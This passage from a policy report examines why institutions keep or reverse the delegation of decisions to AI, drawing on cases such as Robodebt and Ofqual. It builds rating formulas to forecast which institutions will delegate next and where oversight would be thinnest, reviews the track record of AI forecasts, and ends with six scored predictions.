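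An agency that dismisses its examiners creates the same problem for decisions it can't simply stop making. The earlier invented example, in which a human decision cost $50 and was wrong 8% of the time, and an AI decision cost $2 and was wrong 12% of the time, can show why. Delegation was cheaper as long as an error cost the institution less than $1,200. Suppose that hiring and training new examiners adds $40 to each human decision. Going back to people then saves money only if:

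*2 + 0.12 × L > 90 + 0.08 × L*

An agency that has dismissed its examiners would take decisions back from its AI only if the loss per error, *L*, were more than $2,200. If *L* were between $1,200 and $2,200, that agency would keep its AI, while an otherwise identical agency that had never delegated would keep its examiners. A temporary budget cut could therefore lead to lasting delegation.

An office also can't replace its examiners quickly just by spending money. For example, an office that receives 200,000 claims a year might have cut its examiners from 200, who each decided 1,000 claims a year, to 50. If a court switches off its system and replacements take a year to train, the office falls 150,000 claims behind. Even with 200 examiners again, it would only keep up with new claims and never clear the backlog.

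In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care. Johnson and colleagues write that after a court ruled against it, officials scrambled to create a new process and train human assessors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lost about 2,400 claims processors while it was expanding automation, so it would have fewer people to take over if its tools failed.

Contracts can also make it harder for institutions to take decisions back. When Indiana's automated welfare system didn't work as promised, the supplier still expected the state to honour the agreement, and the two sides fought a long and expensive court case.

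### What changed afterwards

England has gone furthest in keeping the decision with people. Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says using AI as the only marker breaks the regulator's rules, which require human judgment. Ofqual sees more promise in AI that checks human markers or helps train them. Its head told members of parliament that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI did most of the marking, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual also objects to AI's bias and inaccuracy, but its emphasis on appeals and public trust reflects the events of 2020.

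Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a powerful public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and said that agencies should make their algorithms available to independent experts. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations fully or in principle and rejected only a call to make cabinet documents easier to obtain. It began consulting on a framework in late 2024, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further $475 million.

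Automated decisions continued elsewhere in the same welfare system. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that 964 jobseekers had lost their payments through an automated process between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that an official had to consider each person's circumstances first, but nobody had updated the process. The government had learned from Robodebt to avoid income averaging, but it had apparently learned much less about checking whether its other systems were lawful.

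The Netherlands created a public algorithm register and had the data-protection authority help coordinate the supervision of algorithms. But until 2023, the student grants agency used its own risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. The government apologised in 2024 because the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migrant background, and set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 of them.

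American cities responded separately, and some, such as Santa Cruz in California, banned predictive policing. Michigan passed a law in 2017 requiring that people make fraud determinations, after its unemployment agency had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. One city's decision to stop using a product does little to stop its neighbours from buying it, and PredPol's technology outlasted its contract in Los Angeles. As Johnson and colleagues recount, the company changed its name to Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, which sells gunshot-detection systems, bought its intellectual property and kept versions of the software.

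### Where errors last longest

In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation withdrew the system but did not reconsider its past decisions. Employers did not look again at rejected job applications, for instance. England's students were an exception. They all got new grades, which they needed within weeks to go to university.

An older Australian error lasted much longer than Robodebt and attracted far less attention. When payslips didn't show which days someone had worked, the welfare agency divided the pay evenly across two or more fortnights. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that it did this where the law did not allow it. Unlike Robodebt, this "income apportionment" usually shifted pay by only a few weeks, and it could make a debt too small as well as too large. Although it was a method of calculating debts and not a fully automated decision,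 it shows how long an error in a standard calculation can go unnoticed.

The practice continued until the law changed in December 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, says the agencies told his office about the problem only in February 2023, after a tribunal had sent some debts back for recalculation. *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) reports that the potentially affected debts are 19 years old on average and that people have fully repaid about 97% of them. The government has since created a compensation scheme that covers repaid debts.

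Robodebt's victims knew something was wrong when a letter demanded thousands of dollars they didn't owe. People who got a slightly inflated bill in 2006 had much less reason to question it, and their cases closed once they paid. By the time the agency admitted the problem, most of them had probably thrown away the payslips that could have shown what they owed.

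## How can the next institutions to delegate be forecast?

Auditors usually examine an automated system after it has already made many mistakes. They could start earlier if they knew which institutions were likely to hand over decisions next, and which of those were likely to leave the results unchecked. Researchers can forecast both by quantifying the explanations tested so far.

The ratings below are this report's own judgments, not the results of a survey or expert panel. They run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and each row covers one kind of decision. A reader who disagrees with a rating can change it and redo the sums.

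| Institution and decision | Caseload pressure | Outside scrutiny of human discretion | Strength of the profession | Fixed rules and digital records | Power to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit agencies: claims | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Health insurers: payment for treatment | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lenders: consumer loans | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Large employers: screening job applicants | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
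| Procurement offices: choosing a bid | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Universities: admissions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Courts: bail and sentencing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hospitals: diagnosis | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The scrutiny column measures attacks on people's judgment. Health insurers get only a 2 because few critics complain that the companies' medical reviewers have too much personal discretion. Critics object instead that the companies deny too much care and, more recently, that they use AI to do it. Procurement officials get a 5 because outsiders often suspect them of favouring particular bidders.

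Benefit agencies get a 3 for rules and records, a compromise between the scores that survivors' claims and disability ratings would get separately. Employers have many digital CVs but few fixed rules about who deserves an interview.

A losing bidder is usually a company that can afford a lawyer, and a defendant in a serious case has a right to one. A rejected job applicant rarely learns why, or whether anyone read the application.

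The university row has the least evidence behind it. Its score of 4 for scrutiny reflects the fight over admissions in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 after critics had attacked the subjective "personal ratings" it gave applicants. Universities in countries that admit students on exam results alone would need a separate row.

### Ranking the institutions by speed

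Caseload pressure (*P*), outside scrutiny (*S*) and fixed rules (*R*) should speed up delegation. A strong profession (*F*) and a strong power to appeal (*A*) should slow it down, so those two ratings are subtracted from six. The weight *w* sets how much scrutiny counts compared with each of the other factors:

*speed = P + w × S + R + (6 − F) + (6 − A)*

If every factor counts equally, *w* is 1, and benefit agencies score 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 20. If the weak-legitimacy explanation is wrong, scrutiny has no effect and *w* is 0. If it is right and scrutiny has a strong effect, *w* might be 3.

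| Institution | No weight on scrutiny (*w* = 0) | Equal weights (*w* = 1) | Triple weight on scrutiny (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 19 (1st) | 22 (1st) | 28 (joint 1st) |
| Large employers | 17 (joint 2nd) | 20 (joint 2nd) | 26 (3rd) |
| Benefit agencies | 16 (4th) | 20 (joint 2nd) | 28 (joint 1st) |
| Health insurers | 17 (joint 2nd) | 19 (4th) | 23 (6th) |
| Universities | 12 (5th) | 16 (5th) | 24 (5th) |
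| Procurement offices | 10 (7th) | 15 (6th) | 25 (4th) |
| Hospitals | 11 (6th) | 12 (joint 7th) | 14 (8th) |
| Courts | 8 (8th) | 12 (joint 7th) | 20 (7th) |

Lenders rank first under all three weights. This is at best weak evidence that the method works, because lenders are known to have delegated early and whoever chose the ratings knew it. Among institutions that still have most of their delegating to do, large employers and benefit agencies rank highest.

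The rank of procurement offices depends most on the weak-legitimacy explanation. They overtake health insurers only if *w* is above about 2.3, meaning that scrutiny matters more than twice as much as caseload or rules. The order of benefit agencies and insurers is more sensitive to *w* and flips at 0.5. Courts and hospitals swap places at *w* = 1 but stay in the bottom three throughout.

Scrutiny might even discourage delegation, as it partly did at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where Congress asked for people to stay in charge. If *w* is set to −1 to represent this, lenders, insurers, employers and benefit agencies still take the top four places, in that order. They also stay in the top four if the formula omits both scrutiny and the strength of the profession, which are nearly everything it takes from Porter.

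The formula separates a fast group from a slow one fairly reliably, but gives little information about the order within each group. With equal weights, three points separate the fourth institution from the fifth, and closing that gap would take one-point errors in three ratings. Benefit agencies and insurers are only one point apart, so a single doubtful rating could reverse their order.

Ranking whole institutions also hides differences inside them. A hospital's billing office, which decides which codes to charge for, might rate 5 for caseload, 1 for scrutiny, 1 for its profession, 4 for rules and 2 for appeals. With equal weights, that adds up to 19, the same as the insurers and seven points above diagnosis in the same hospital. In KFF's *AI: Show Me the Outcomes* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, who runs the health company Cityblock, estimates that about 60% of health-care AI investment goes to billing,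 coding and risk adjustment. Pennic (2026), in *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work*, reports that 73 health-system leaders expect the front-runners to automate about 62% of administrative tasks by 2030. Innovaccer, which planned to approve every Medicare request in Ohio automatically, sells such software, so its survey probably leans towards optimism. By both figures, however, the money and ambition are in administrative work rather than doctors' work.

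### Ranking them by thinness of oversight

An institution can delegate early and still check the results well. Heavy caseloads leave little time for each review, a weak profession gives reviewers little standing to disagree, and people who can't appeal leave errors in place. Fixed rules work in the other direction here. They speed up delegation, but they also make a wrong decision easier to prove, because an auditor can compare it with the rule. This gives:

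*thinness = P + (6 − F) + (6 − R) + (6 − A)*

Large employers score 19 out of 20 (5 + 5 + 4 + 5). Benefit agencies follow with 16, then lenders and health insurers with 15 each, hospitals with 13, universities with 12, and courts and procurement offices with 10. The scores exclude scrutiny of officials because it can make delegation more or less likely. It may produce critics who also examine the machine, or officials who don't want the machine examined.

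Employers still rank first if appeals count double or if fixed rules are dropped from the sum. The order of benefit agencies and lenders is less certain, because lenders move ahead when fixed rules are dropped. The scores describe how thin oversight would be if an institution delegated the decision, so a hospital's score of 13 is not evidence that software is diagnosing patients unchecked today.

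The two rankings share three of their five components, which accounts for some of their overlap. Employers' position is still worth taking seriously because they rank near the top for speed despite a 2 for rules, which lowers their speed score. They also have less in place to correct their mistakes than any other institution on the list.

### How past AI forecasts have fared

Most people who forecast AI progress over the past 18 months underestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from several groups, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies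 had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026.

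Other comparisons of forecasts with results are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for most benchmarks were close to the results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey about the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete 80% of the time. Experts and superforecasters expected about three and a half hours by December, but Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

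Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an extremely rapid takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, later revised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit among five settled predictions. The site picks the loudest claims it can find, so this 20% hit rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Two of the misses concern delegation. One predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and the other that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

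### Why those results may not carry over

Todd's scorecard gives reason not to speed up every forecast. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. They were too low again, but by far less than in mathematics. Most also correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. Nardo argues that forecasters did well on capabilities by extending steady trends, which politics lacks.

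Delegation is on the political side of this divide, because an agency needs money, legal authority and someone willing to take the blame before it can use a model that already works. Brookings notes that the US federal budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it funds, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do long before it can buy any. The model it budgeted for may be obsolete by the time the money arrives.

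Even in private business, a job can last longer than the technology it depends on. In *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the forecaster Patrick Molgaard notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made their task obsolete. That is a decline of about 13% a year.

Supplier revenue is a poor guide to which institutions will delegate next, because IBM earns the same from its contract with the VA whether employees read every file or click "approve" without reading. An accurate forecast of IBM's sales could therefore miss the handover of decisions. Past adoption may also be a poor guide, because the model by Banerjee and colleagues implies that delegation may come in jumps, so adoption could stay flat until shortly before the switch.

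Better capability still matters because it makes AI cheaper and more accurate. As language models improve, the rules column in the ratings should also matter somewhat less.

### What experts predict about adoption

Expert panels have mostly forecast what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for instance, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition includes AI that costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An agency trying to save money would keep its examiners at that price, even if the AI were better.

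Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) is closer to the subject. Pew and Elon University asked 540 technologists, executives, academics and others whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives, and 56% said no while 44% said yes. Pew calls the exercise nonscientific, and the question was about people's control over the technology around them, not about who would decide their benefit claims.

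The consultancy Gartner has made the most specific forecasts. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029, 60% of government agencies would use AI agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens, up from less than 10% in 2025. Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments would use agents for routine decisions by 2028. Neither forecast is much help in predicting delegation as defined here, because a transaction can be a change of address, and a government could meet the wording of the 2028 forecast with one agent in one office. Gartner also advises the officials who buy these systems, so it has some interest in making them feel they are behind.

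*Governments to deploy AI agents, tighten oversight by 2029* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gartner also expects 70% of agencies to require explainable AI and a human in the loop by 2029. These forecasts could all come true if agencies automate most routine decisions and have an employee sign each one in a few seconds.

In Stanford Report's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (2025), the law professor Julian Nyarko predicted that courts might move on from asking whether AI can write to asking "How well, on what, and at what risk?" This is consistent with courts' place near the bottom of the speed ranking, although Nyarko was discussing legal work in general, not who decides sentences.

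### Six predictions

The probabilities below are also this reference's own estimates. The 2026 inventory means the US government's next consolidated list of AI uses. The two predictions about it lapse if it isn't published by the end of 2027.

| Prediction | Settled by | Probability | Result that would count against an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2026 inventory, at least half of deployed high-impact uses lack some required safeguard information | End of 2027 | 70% | If true, against the idea that high stakes make agencies cautious |
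| Agencies with over 15,000 employees report at least 70% of all uses in that inventory | End of 2027 | 85% | If false, against cost, since large agencies can spread it over more cases |
| In the Census Bureau's last business survey of 2027, a larger share of finance and insurance firms than of health-care firms use AI | Early 2028 | 85% | If false, against market competition |
| Patients and doctors appeal under 20% of the denials that Medicare Advantage plans issue in 2026, and win over 70% of those appeals at least in part | End of 2028 | 80% | Against little power to object, if appeals rise sharply and plans still cut human review |
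| VA confirms that software alone has granted a disability claim | End of 2028 | 20% | If false although models read medical files reliably, against fixed rules and records |
| Albania awards a public contract that an AI system chose and no official approved | End of 2028 | 6% | If true, in favour of weak legitimacy; if false, almost no evidence |

Most of the probabilities start from the latest figure and allow for some change. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information in 2025, but that was before the April 2026 deadline for safeguards. Large agencies' share of the inventory rose from 69% to 76% in a year, so the prediction would fail only if the share dropped almost to its 2024 level.

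None of the predictions uses the number of AI uses that agencies label high-impact, because agencies can change that number without changing how they use AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's human-resources agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the label. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that a month later an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better. The advice could lower the count, and the criticism could raise it.

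Because the business survey counts any use of AI, health care could pull ahead simply because more doctors dictate their notes to a chatbot.

The Albanian prediction shows how little some tests can reveal. Suppose there is one chance in four that distrust is a main driver of delegation in procurement. If it is, the event has a 12% chance of happening by 2028, and if it isn't, 4%. Together these give the forecast:

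*0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%*

If Albania let an AI award a contract, the chance that distrust is a main driver of delegation would rise from 25% to 50%. If it didn't, the chance would fall only to about 23%, because almost everyone expected that result.

A fairer test of the weak-legitimacy explanation would start with the federal agencies that courts or legislators criticised in 2025 and 2026 for biased or inconsistent decisions by their staff. It would match each with a similar agency that had not drawn such criticism, and only then check which agencies had added high-impact AI uses that decide cases. If the criticised agencies had added no more than the others, that would count against the explanation. On the evidence so far, this is the more likely result.

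It is hard to test whether imitation predicts adoption, because agencies mostly don't publish the necessary information. If agencies copy one another, those that share a supplier should adopt a tool at about the same time, and finding no such clusters would be evidence against imitation. But most entries in the 2025 inventory include no details of how the tool was developed.

Once the six results are in, anyone can score the predictions. The usual method squares the difference between each probability and its outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. If the probabilities here are well judged, they should score about 0.14, although with only six results, luck could change the score a lot.

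People who forecast which institutions will delegate next may well be too confident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

AI systems could soon offer a second opinion on which institutions will delegate next. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but that nobody knows how well this holds for unusual ones, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chances of another. Whether losing a lawsuit over biased examiners makes an agency more likely to delegate is a conditional question.
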